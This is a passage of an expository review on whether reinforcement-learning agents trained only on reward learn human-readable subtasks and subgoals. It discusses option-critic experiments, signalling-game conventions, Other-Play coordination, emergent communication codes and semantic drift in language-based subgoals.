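One early result points the other way. Bacon and colleagues trained option-critic in the four rooms, with the goal in the east doorway and a random starting cell in each episode. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random place in the lower right room. The agents with options recovered faster, on average over 350 runs, than two kinds of agent without them. The learned options were also more likely to stop near the doorways, although nothing in the training marked doorways as special. Kamat and Precup saw the same pattern when they trained option-critic in the four rooms.

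Training only the return can therefore divide a task roughly where a person would, which the argument allows. One possible explanation is the weight $\mu$ in the gradient. Every trip between rooms has to go through a doorway, so doorways probably get more updates than most other cells. If updates can only raise the chance of stopping, the most visited cells will tend to reach a high chance first. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is correct, the pattern should also appear at a busy spot in the middle of a room, and it should fade as the chance of stopping rises in less visited cells.

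Harutyunyan and colleagues' own method shows a similar effect more clearly, since it leaves a tie even though its objective was written specifically to produce good subtasks. They stopped training the stopping rules on the return and instead rewarded each option for ending in a predictable place. Training minimises the entropy of the option's final state, a measure of how spread out its possible end states are. An option reaches the minimum if it always ends in the same state, whichever state that is. They note that the learning dynamics then determine the state, and in their experiments the algorithm favoured the states that the agent visited most.

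### Options with no duration

Agents trained with option-critic learn faster when they have more options, but this may not be because they divide the task up better. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested that explanation by removing the options' duration.

The researchers trained agents with one, two, four or eight options for 1,000 episodes in a four-room grid with 103 possible starting cells. Each move gave a reward of −1. In one group, the agents learned when to stop each option, as usual. In the other, every option had to stop after every move, so an option was only a label that the manager picked again in each cell. Both groups used the same 350 random seeds, so the runs could be compared in pairs. After training, the researchers froze the agents and calculated exactly how many steps each would need on average, with a limit of 1,000. The results are averages over five versions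 of the grid, which differ in how often the agent slips into a neighbouring cell or jumps to a random one.

| Number of options | Learned stopping rules | Forced stop after every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

Eight options cut the number of steps by a factor of about eight in both groups. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The gain from extra options therefore didn't depend on where the subtasks ended, or even on whether they lasted longer than one move.

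This supports the second step of the argument, though perhaps less strongly than it appears from the table. If the learned stopping rules had already come close to stopping at every move, the two groups were using nearly the same decomposition. A harder test would keep the workers the same and compare, say, options that stop only in doorways with options that stop only in the middle of rooms.

The learned stopping rules did matter under a different reward. Liu and Jing gave the agents +1 at the goal and nothing otherwise, and counted steps during the last 100 episodes of training. With learned stopping rules, agents with two options needed 12% to 24% fewer steps, agents with four needed about the same number, and agents with eight needed 11% to 37% more. The likely reason is that a stopping rule can block exploration. In one of the paper's examples, a good option gives a reward three times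 in four, and a bad one always gives half that reward. If the good option fails on both of its first two tries, the agent estimates its value at zero. The manager would choose it again because it has tried it so rarely, but the bad option is already running and never stops, because its estimated value is higher. With forced stops, the agent would recover. Liu and Jing also construct a case in which blocking exploration helps.

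If the manager and the stopping rule use the same values, and $V$ is the maximum, training provably moves toward a rule that stops at every step. The proof depends on the convention that an option tied for best should stop, after which the manager can pick it again. Under the opposite convention, the agent would continue with the tied option. So even here, someone has to decide by hand what to do when stopping and continuing are worth the same.

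### Eight attempts at the same task

If the extra options don't help by dividing up the task, their benefit needs another explanation, and Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in how the workers learn. In the standard settings, a worker puts almost all its probability on one action after very little evidence. It starts with four equally likely moves in a cell, and if one of them looks better than expected by 0.008, a single update raises that move's probability to about 71%. A slightly larger difference raises it to nearly 100%. The worker then hardly ever tries the other moves in that cell, so it can't learn that its choice was wrong. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis, and they count an option as necrotic in a cell if it has settled on a move that no optimal policy would make there.

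Adding options did not improve the individual options. In the version of the grid where half of all moves end in a random jump, a typical option was stuck on a wrong move in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But different options were stuck in different cells, so the share of cells where every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. If the options had failed independently, the last figure would have been about 1.5%. With eight options, the manager picked a stuck one in 43% of cells even though a usable one was available.

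On this account, the options provide redundancy. Each one is a flawed attempt at the whole task, and the manager does better with more attempts to choose from. If so, fixing the workers' flaws should remove the benefit of having many options.

Liu and Jing tested this with a reward only at the goal. Halfway through training, they copied each agent and made the worker in one copy move randomly 10% of the time. They turned the random moves off before the final evaluation. With a single option, the unchanged agents needed 306.7 steps on average and the exploring agents needed 55.4, and exploring helped on all 350 seeds. With eight options, the unchanged agents needed 56.4 steps and the exploring agents 60.4. One option with the added exploration therefore did about as well as eight options without it.

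The environments are small. The main grid has 104 open cells, and the neural-network experiments use continuous versions of the same floor plan, with 50 seeds each. The test for necrosis also requires knowing which moves are optimal, which is usually infeasible outside small environments like these. There seems to be no independent replication or published reply yet. The paper makes a strong case that the gain from adding options in this well-known experiment had little to do with subtasks, but its results don't rule out that learned subtasks help elsewhere.

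### Hierarchy as a way to explore

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) had reached a similar conclusion seven years earlier on harder tasks, using a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor in one task, push an obstacle aside to reach a target in another, and push a small block to a given place in the other two. Hierarchical agents did well, while agents without a hierarchy made hardly any progress.

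The hierarchy might have helped the robot find useful experience, or it might have made it easier to learn from that experience. To separate these effects, Nachum and colleagues trained a "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent had no hierarchy and chose the forces at the robot's joints directly, but it learned from a mix of 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's. When its updates used rewards from several steps at a time, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped corridor. Non-hierarchical agents that used multi-step updates but collected all their own experience still made little progress.

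Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a hierarchy. One method switched at random between an agent that pursued the task reward and an agent that walked towards random targets. Another trained five ordinary agents and picked one at random to act every few steps. Each method roughly matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. They ran only five seeds per setting and did not test whether the subtasks would transfer to new tasks.

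The hierarchy helped to find the behaviour, but a flat agent could then learn much the same behaviour and earn a similar return. This counts against the idea that training on the return preserves a useful decomposition. However, the results also suggest how training might favour readable subtasks. If subtasks such as "go to that spot" lead to better exploration, a system that happens to have them may learn faster, even if others could eventually earn the same return. Nachum and colleagues found that exploring in terms of places was useful. But they had fixed the robot's goals as positions relative to itself to keep the comparison simple, so the robot did not have to discover that places make good goals. They also did not compare these goals with equally effective ones that a person couldn't read.

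### Could a person read the options?

None of these experiments measured intelligibility directly, but Klissarov and colleagues write that interpretability "naturally emerges" when options learn from the task reward, citing the doorway maps among other examples. Some of the examples are convincing, though limited. When Bacon and colleagues trained option-critic on the Atari game Seaquest with only two options, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. In a pinball game with up to four options, the agent regularly used one near the goal.

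In these cases, though, researchers described the options after training, which is easier than predicting behaviour. To show that a decomposition is human-intelligible, one would have to ask people to watch some episodes and name the options, then test whether the names helped them predict what the agent did in new episodes.

Liu and Jing's count of stuck cells comes closest to measuring intelligibility, since it examines what each option does in every cell. If someone names an option "go to the east doorway" after seeing a few paths, but the option has settled on a wrong move in 59% of the cells, the name will often give a wrong prediction. But the count measures competence, not intelligibility. An option might go wrong in a regular way that people learn to expect, or it might make the right move in every cell and still match nothing they would name. The repaired agent with one option is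 an extreme case, since it performs well but its only subtask is the whole task.

A learned stopping rule may also look meaningful without helping the agent. The doorway maps come from nearly the same environment as Liu and Jing's main results, in which the agents did equally well when they had to stop after every move. A stop at a doorway therefore may not show that the agent has finished a stage of its plan.

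### Rewarding options for being different

Kamat and Precup tried to prevent degenerate hierarchies with a diversity bonus, an extra reward when the options would act differently in the same state. The agent receives

$$R_{\text{aug}} = (1 - \tau)\, R + \tau\, R_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\tau$ sets the weight of the bonus. They also changed the stopping rules so that options tend to end where they differ most. This worked well as a repair. Both options stayed in use on the locomotion tasks, where ordinary option-critic had come to rely on one, and the agents usually performed better too. The videos and diagrams include some behaviour that is easy to describe. In a task where the agent had to find a red box in a room, one option turned on the spot until the box came into view and the other walked towards it.

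The bonus does not favour such options over less readable ones that differ just as much. In an open room with the goal in the top right corner, one option could always move right and the other always up. They disagree in every cell, so they earn the full bonus, and a person can easily name them. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, one option could instead move right on black cells and up on white ones, while the other does the reverse. These options also disagree in every cell and earn the same bonus, and away from the walls every move still brings the agent closer to the goal. But both options now move the agent towards the corner in a staircase pattern, so someone watching would probably give them the same name.

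## Subgoals as codes whose meaning is a convention

Anyone using a manager's signals to predict what the agent will do next has to know the code that the manager shares with the worker. The reward rules out some codes, because a worker that misreads a signal ends up in the wrong place. A game from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* makes it possible to count the remaining codes.

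### Counting the perfect codes

In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of several situations has come up and sends one of a fixed set of signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the situation, and chooses a response. Each situation has one correct response, and both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver gives it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one of three doors is open, and only the manager can see which. It sends A, B or C, and the worker walks to the left, middle or right door. The manager could use A for left, B for middle and C for right, or it could use B for left, C for middle and A for right. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to give each door its own signal, and for each of them the worker has exactly one way of responding that always leads to the open door. With $n$ situations, $n$ signals and $n$ responses, there are $n!$ perfect codes (24 for four situations and 3,628,800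 for ten), and all of them earn a reward of 1 every time.

The reward still rules out most combinations of manager and worker behavior. The manager has $3^3 = 27$ ways of choosing a signal for each door, and the worker has 27 ways of responding to the signals, which gives 729 combinations. If the manager sends A whichever door is open, for instance, the worker can only guess and is right a third of the time. Training on the reward can reject the 723 combinations that sometimes fail, but it can't distinguish among the other six.

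Early luck can determine the code instead. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) models learning with urns. In the usual version, the sender has an urn for each situation with one ball per signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal with one ball per response. Each draws a ball from the relevant urn and puts it back, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind they drew. Suppose the left door is open in the first round, the manager (the sender) happens to draw B, and the worker (the receiver) happens to go left. The manager's urn for the left door now holds two B balls out of four, so its chance of sending B for that door has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. The worker's chance of going left when it receives B has risen in the same way. A few more successes like this can establish B as the signal for the left door.

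Lewis used the word "convention" for an arbitrary solution to a coordination problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most philosophical accounts treat conventions as "up to us". The labels A, B and C in the corridor were conventions in this sense. Philosophers have usually thought of conventions as belonging to groups, whereas a manager and a worker may be two parts of one agent. But *Convention for One* (2026) argues that a single person can also have conventions, which coordinate their past and future selves. A private abbreviation in a diary might be an example. *David Lewis in the lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reports that small groups playing signalling games quickly developed conventions for what the signals meant.

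Knowing the code from one training run doesn't help an outsider read the signals from another. Two perfect codes picked at random agree on one signal on average, however many signals there are. With four doors, a person who reads one system's signals using another system's code is therefore right a quarter of the time on average, the same as guessing.

*Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) notes that in standard models of large populations that mix at random, everyone ends up with one of the two perfect codes for the two-situation game. It can be either code, so spreading a code more widely doesn't determine which one it will be. When the paper's agents could choose whom to interact with, they didn't always settle on a shared code, since they could also solve the problem by choosing suitable partners.

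### Goals that point in a direction

A designer can narrow the choice by rewarding the worker for one particular reading of the signal, as Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues did in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their agent is a neural network with a manager and a worker, and they could have trained all of it on the task reward, with gradients reaching the manager through the worker's actions. They decided against this because it would deprive the manager's goals of "any semantic meaning". The goal would be one more hidden layer, and the worker could learn to undo any recoding of it, as with the rotated goal vectors.

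They trained the two parts separately instead. The manager turns what the agent sees into a list of features, $s_t$, and outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of those features. The worker gets an extra reward for moving the features that way:

$$r^{I}_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i})$$

The formula uses the cosine to compare each of the last $c$ goals ($c = 10$ in the experiments) with how the features have changed since the manager set that goal. The cosine is 1 if the change is in the goal's direction, 0 if it is at a right angle and −1 if it is in the opposite direction. For the goal $(1, 0)$ and a change of $(3, 4)$, the cosine is 3/5. The manager learns only from the task reward. When the agent does better than expected, training turns the goal towards the direction in which the features moved over the next ten steps.

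This connects the goal to something besides the worker's learned behavior. The goal $(1, 0)$ now refers to an increase in the first feature. If we rotated the goals but not the features, the worker would earn its extra reward for moving in the wrong direction.

However, the network also learns the features, so the first feature could be a mixture of the character's height on the screen, an enemy's position and the time since the last jump. In the published network the features can't be negative, which rules out most rotations of the features and goals together, but reordering both in the same way still changes nothing. With $d$ features there are $d!$ possible orders.

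The worker also isn't fully bound to the goal, because it maximises the task's return plus $\alpha$ times the return from the extra reward. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the worker can either follow the goal and gain 1 in extra reward or ignore it and gain 0.6 on the task. Following the goal is worth only 0.5, so the worker learns to ignore it. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried a worker that learned from the extra reward alone, and it scored lower than the full system. In some games, the best $\alpha$ was below 1. Holding the worker strictly to the meaning of its goals can therefore lower performance.

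The goals were partly readable. For each step in the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers found the later frame that best matched the goal's direction. The most frequent matches were sensible waypoints toward a key. Two of them, a ladder and the key, roughly matched subgoals that other researchers had earlier set by hand. In Seaquest, the researchers took a goal that the manager had used, kept sending it to the worker for a whole episode and recorded what the submarine did. One such goal made it surface for air.

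This is better evidence than a label that someone attaches after watching a normal game, particularly in Seaquest, where the researchers changed the signal themselves. But a person can't read these goals directly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had to search through the frames to translate each vector into a picture, and they then judged the pictures themselves. They also trained a version in which the goals were learned through the worker's gradients. It performed significantly worse, but comparing scores doesn't test the claim that such goals lose their meaning.

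### Partners who did not train together

A person reading an agent's subgoals is in a similar position to a player who joins a team after it has finished training. Researchers call cooperation with such a partner zero-shot coordination. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty with ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they get a lever's payoff only if they both pull it. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9.

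The usual way to train for this is self-play, in which one agent controls both players. It settles on one of the nine better levers and gets 1.0 every time. A second training run also settles on one of the nine. If we pair a player from each run, they match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the lever that pays slightly less, but self-play avoids that lever because it lowers the training score.

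Other-Play changes what training maximises. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game the same, which here are the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, $J$ is their expected return and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random. In practice, each player sees its own shuffled version of the game in every episode. A pair that has agreed on the third lever now matches only one time in nine and averages 0.11. A pair that pulls the 0.9 lever isn't affected by the shuffling and still gets 0.9, so training chooses that lever. In the experiment, players from separate Other-Play runs coordinated on it.

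Hu and colleagues then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give hints that point out all the cards of one colour or one rank. The best possible score is 25. Permuting the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used these permutations as the relabellings. They trained twelve agents with each method, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

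| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods did about equally well with their training partners, so that score can't be used to predict how badly ordinary self-play does with unfamiliar partners. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to get the partner's first card discarded, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card. Card prediction, an extra task in which the agent predicts whether a card can be played or discarded, helped slightly more on its own than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on information grounded in the game.

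They also asked 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but the difference is large. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so agreement between separate training runs doesn't show that a person could follow the code.

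Other-Play doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. One of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are permuted. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a more basic problem in a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round they see what the other did. The levers look alike, so the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. Either rule gives an expected total of 0.5, and both work however the levers are relabelled. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the expected total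 is −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a tie-breaking function. Each side trains several policies, scores them with the same randomly generated neural network and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal for the problem as they formalised it, but they consider it unsatisfactory because the players now have to share an arbitrary network instead of an arbitrary lever. A natural preference for simpler rules might justify repeating the successful choice, but this preference would have to come from outside the game's payoffs.

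In a pure signalling game, Other-Play would remove the code, because randomly shuffling three signals between the manager and the worker makes every code succeed a third of the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a failure in a game where two agents can point at cards for seven steps and must then pick the same one of five. Positions and colours are shuffled separately for each agent. Self-play agents coordinated perfectly with their training partners but were at chance with others, while Other-Play agents were at chance with both.

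The researchers then let each agent see where its partner's attention had been, and trained the agents to attend to the same card. Agents from separate runs now succeeded 82% of the time. Without the part of training that tied attention to the cards, the score fell back to chance. The agents needed a signal connected to something both could see. The tests used only AI partners, so we don't know whether a person could use the signal.

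### Perfect scores with unreadable codes

Agents can also invent a code with several symbols per message, which can have structure that a person might work out. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tests whether training on the task reward produces such structure. An answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner doesn't see the object but knows which two attributes it has to report, such as colour and shape. Each agent sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guesses. Each agent gets +1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise.

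The researchers trained on 80% of the objects and kept the rest for testing. They then made the communication more and more restricted.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. For instance, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. Like a codebook, this scheme has no entries for new objects.

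Kottur and colleagues found the agents' code very difficult to interpret, even though there were three questions for the objects' three attributes and twelve answers for their twelve attribute values. The questioner used its first symbol to identify the pair of attributes, and its second had no consistent use. The answerer used its two symbols jointly to pick out one of the 16 possible combinations of values. Its second symbol meant nothing without the first, and the same symbol meant different things for different questions.

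The code became compositional, with each symbol making its own contribution to the message, only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Without that memory, the answerer's response to a question could not depend on the round. The questioner now used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style, and the answer 1 to a question about colour always meant blue.

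This code is one of 82,944 compositional codes that can earn the full reward, not counting the order in which the questioner asks. The questioner can assign its three symbols to the attributes in 6 ways, and the answerer can assign its four symbols to the values of each attribute in 24 ways, which gives 6 × 24³ codes. The restrictions favoured a type of code that a person can learn from a table of 15 entries, but they left the entries arbitrary.

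### Pressure towards structure

Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, got readable structure with less severe restrictions. Their agents move around a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each has a private goal, which may require another agent to do something, such as go to the green landmark. They can send up to 20 symbols, which start with no meaning. Training produced separate symbols for actions, landmark colours and, when there were enough agents, the agents themselves. One agent might send the equivalent of "go to, red, blue agent".

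Three additions to the task reward probably helped. Sending a symbol had a small cost. The agents also got a reward when they could predict each other's goals, which encouraged messages that were clear to other agents. And a vocabulary reward favoured symbols that were already common. With $n$ symbols sent so far, $n_k$ of them symbol $k$, each new use of $k$ earns

$$\log p(c_k), \qquad p(c_k) = \frac{n_k}{\alpha + n - 1}$$

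where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer sets (it has nothing to do with the weight in FeUdal Networks). Take $\alpha = 1$ and suppose the agents have referred to the same landmark 100 times. If they used two synonyms equally often, each further use earns $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. If they always used one symbol, it earns 0. The reward therefore removes synonyms, but it depends only on the counts, so exchanging two symbols throughout leaves it the same.

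Mordatch and Abbeel also credit training on a variety of tasks. When there was only one landmark, the agents formed no symbol for it, since the context already made the destination clear. Someone reading the messages without seeing the scene would not know the destination. A hard limit on vocabulary size had helped Kottur and colleagues, but it worked badly here because training with a smaller maximum got stuck on codes that merged different concepts.

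These results challenge the third step of the underdetermination argument, which assumes that nothing else in training favours readable decompositions. Small vocabularies, limited memory and varied tasks can favour codes with parts that a person can learn one by one. But researchers had to choose these conditions, and the English words in the examples are labels that Mordatch and Abbeel added for readers. A subgoal written in English gets its initial meaning from outside the game, though training can change how the agents use it.

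### What success shows about a code

A high score doesn't even show that every signal has a meaning. Kottur and colleagues' agents with 64 symbols were right about every training object, although the answerer mostly ignored the questions. A worker in a hierarchy can usually observe the state directly, so it may need even less from its manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues designed their network so that the worker couldn't replace the goal with a constant input. This guarantees that the goal influences the worker's actions, but the goal's meaning could still change from one situation to the next.

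Success is more informative when the worker has no other way to know what to do. With four situations, four signals and four responses, there are 65,536 combinations of a sending rule and a response rule, and perfect success rules out all but 24. An observer who sees what the worker does after three of the signals can then work out the fourth by elimination. This works only if each signal has one fixed meaning. With a codebook like the one for the 64 objects, the observer has to learn every entry separately.

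Success in new situations is better evidence of structure than success in training. All three of Kottur and colleagues' codes worked perfectly on the training objects, and their performance differed only on new objects. Someone who knows the 15 entries of the compositional code can predict a whole conversation about an object never discussed before. Even the agents that invented the 64-symbol codebook usually failed on new objects.

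## Subgoals written in natural language and the drift of their meaning

Agents that invent a code have to settle its meaning during training. A manager that writes its subgoals in English seems to avoid this, because "build a spearman" already means the same thing to the manager, the worker and any human reader. If such phrases keep their meaning during training, the third step of the underdetermination argument fails, because earlier training on human text would favour subgoals that people understand.

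The reward doesn't guarantee this, since it has no term for using words as people use them. Semantic drift is a change during training in what a system uses words to mean, away from their ordinary meaning. (*Mimosa Framework* (2026) uses the same term for an agent that gradually departs from its objective during a long task, which is a different problem.)

A message can drift in meaning and still be good English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives the example of a message that should convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". Unconstrained agents might use "floopy globber", while agents that have to write fluent English might use "democracy is a political system". Either works if the receiver knows what it stands for. The second is worse for a human reader, who may not notice that anything is wrong.

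*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In the paper's game, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick the one described.

- Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. One speaker produced "it is camping camping", with many more repetitions.
- Semantic drift affects the literal meaning. Another speaker wrote "tree" for the ground.
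- Pragmatic drift leaves a sentence fluent and true, but the trained listener takes more from it than a person would. One speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The listener still picked the right one, while a person could only guess.

To study pragmatic drift separately, the researchers let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. When training adjusted only the rule for choosing, the trained listener's accuracy was 88% and people's was 92%. When training could also adjust both agents' vision networks, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The changes were small but went in opposite directions, even though every message was a human description of the right picture.

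### English on the way to German

Lee and colleagues measured drift in a translation game, where they could compare each message with a correct one. The first agent translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Each agent had already learned its translation step from human translations. The researchers then trained the two together on picture captions, rewarding the first agent when its English made the correct German more likely. They scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

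| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the human translations | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and fluency reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| All three rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. Much of the loss was structural. For example, one message ended with the word "table" six times in a row. But one model also used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the reference had "child", although no training data connected the two words. In the published examples, the second agent correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German word for "child".

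The fluency reward came from a separate language model that scored how likely each message was as English. The image reward came from a model that matched captions to pictures, so a message about a punk would get a low score when paired with a picture of a toddler. Lee and colleagues found no swaps like "punk" when they used both rewards.

The two extra rewards also improved the German, so readable English didn't reduce the agents' performance here. Training on the task reward alone had produced a worse code. This result fits better with the claim that the task reward doesn't select for readable messages than with the claim that it selects against them.

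### Two words and a second task

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies latent language policies, the case closest to a manager with written subgoals. In these policies, an instructor writes a short description of a subgoal and an executor turns it into actions. The paper examines whether training on several tasks keeps the meaning of the descriptions stable.

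Suppose a robot has swapped the meanings of two orders, "fetch the red box" and "fetch the blue box". When the instructor wants both boxes and gives both orders, both boxes still arrive and the reward is the same. When the instructor wants only the red box and asks for it, the robot brings the blue one. Training on this second task can detect the swap, but there are two ways to repair it. The robot can relearn the orders, or the instructor can learn to ask for the blue box when it wants the red one.

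Jacob and colleagues analysed which of these happens in a signalling game with two messages. The instructor sees a triangle or a square, equally often, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor then pushes a button. In the first task, the triangle calls for red and the square for blue. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both use the words properly or both reverse them:

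$$J = \theta_I \theta_E + (1 - \theta_I)(1 - \theta_E)$$

The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = 2\theta_E - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = 2\theta_I - 1$$

(The paper's version has an extra factor of one half, which changes only the speed of learning.) Each agent therefore moves towards the ordinary meaning only while the other uses it more than half the time. As both follow their gradients, the difference between $\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ shrinks, and their sum moves further from 1. Both probabilities end at 1 if the sum starts above 1, and at 0 if it starts below 1. When they end at 0, the agents still succeed every time, but with the two messages swapped.

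For example, an executor that starts at 0.6 and an instructor that starts at 0.3 initially succeed 46% of the time. The instructor improves slightly at first, but the executor gets worse faster because the instructor is usually wrong. Once the executor drops below 0.5, both fall toward 0, so an executor that began by understanding the words better than chance ends up completely reversing their meaning.

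Now add a second task in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. It has its own instructor but shares the executor. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, which is right in the first task and wrong in the second. Apart from constant factors, the three probabilities change as follows:

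$$\dot\theta_1 \propto \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \dot\theta_2 \propto \tfrac{1}{2} - \theta_E, \qquad \dot\theta_E \propto \theta_1 - \theta_2$$

If both instructors start at 0.3, their effects on the executor cancel at first. But the executor understands the messages 60% of the time, so the first instructor does better by sending "push red" for the triangle more often, and the second by sending it less often. This makes $\theta_1$ larger than $\theta_2$, which moves the executor further towards the ordinary meaning. That shift strengthens the learning signal for both instructors. By the theorem, if the executor starts above 0.5 and the instructors start at the same value, the executor always ends at 1.

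The swapped code would still earn the full reward on both tasks if all three agents used it, so the second task doesn't break the tie in the reward. Instead, it makes the code that training reaches depend on the executor's initial understanding, which comes from pretraining. An executor that started at 0.4 would end up reversing the words.

Jacob and colleagues stress that these are the simplest possible agents. Each has a single parameter, which builds in the assumption that different messages should lead to different actions. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, and the second task exactly reverses the first. The result also depends on the instructors starting at the same value. If the executor starts at 0.6, the first instructor at 0.3 and the second at 0.5, the same equations lead back to the swapped code.

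The model also partly supports the objection that English fixes the meaning in advance. In it, even with only one task, if the executor starts above 0.5, the meaning drifts only if the instructor starts below 0.5 and so picks the wrong word more often than the right one.

### Spearmen and swordsmen

Jacob and colleagues then tested the effect of task variety in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds units such as archers and cavalry, and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. Some units are especially effective against others. Earlier researchers had recorded 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. Both agents first learned to imitate these people. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw.

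The instructor could only choose among the 500 most common human instructions, so it couldn't write bad English, which ruled out structural drift. In the multitask version, one executor trained on three sets of rules, each with its own instructor. The rules differed in how effective the units were against one another.

To measure drift, they replaced the executor's usual instructor with one trained only to imitate people. An executor that relies on private meanings should do worse with this partner. The table gives win rates under the original rules.

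| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the human-imitating instructor |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One set of rules, three times as many games | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |

The multitask executor had played the standard number of games under each of three sets of rules, so the fairer comparison is with the executor in the second row, which also played extra games. With the unfamiliar instructor, the multitask executor leads it by only 1.5 points, compared with 12 points over the executor without extra games. In three further tests, which used instructors trained under other rules, its lead over the second-row executor was between 2.4 and 4.2 points. These differences are small but, according to the paper, statistically significant. The second-row executor does lose more when its instructor changes, about 28 points compared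 with 16 for the multitask executor. Some of each loss is unrelated to language, because an instructor that only imitates people is also a weaker strategist.

Most of the ordinary meaning seems to have survived in every case. Before reinforcement learning, the two imitating agents won 30.3% of their games together. The imitating instructor won 48.4% with the executor from the first row, so joint training made the executor more useful even to a partner that used words as people do.

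A second test checked whether individual words kept their meaning. The researchers instructed the executors to build a particular unit and recorded which unit they built. For each unit named, they calculated the share of wrong units, then added up the shares. An executor that always built the right unit would score 0. The single-task executor scored 2.98 and the multitask executor 1.98, about a third lower. The paper gives no score for the executor before reinforcement learning, and some of the mismatch may already have existed at that point.

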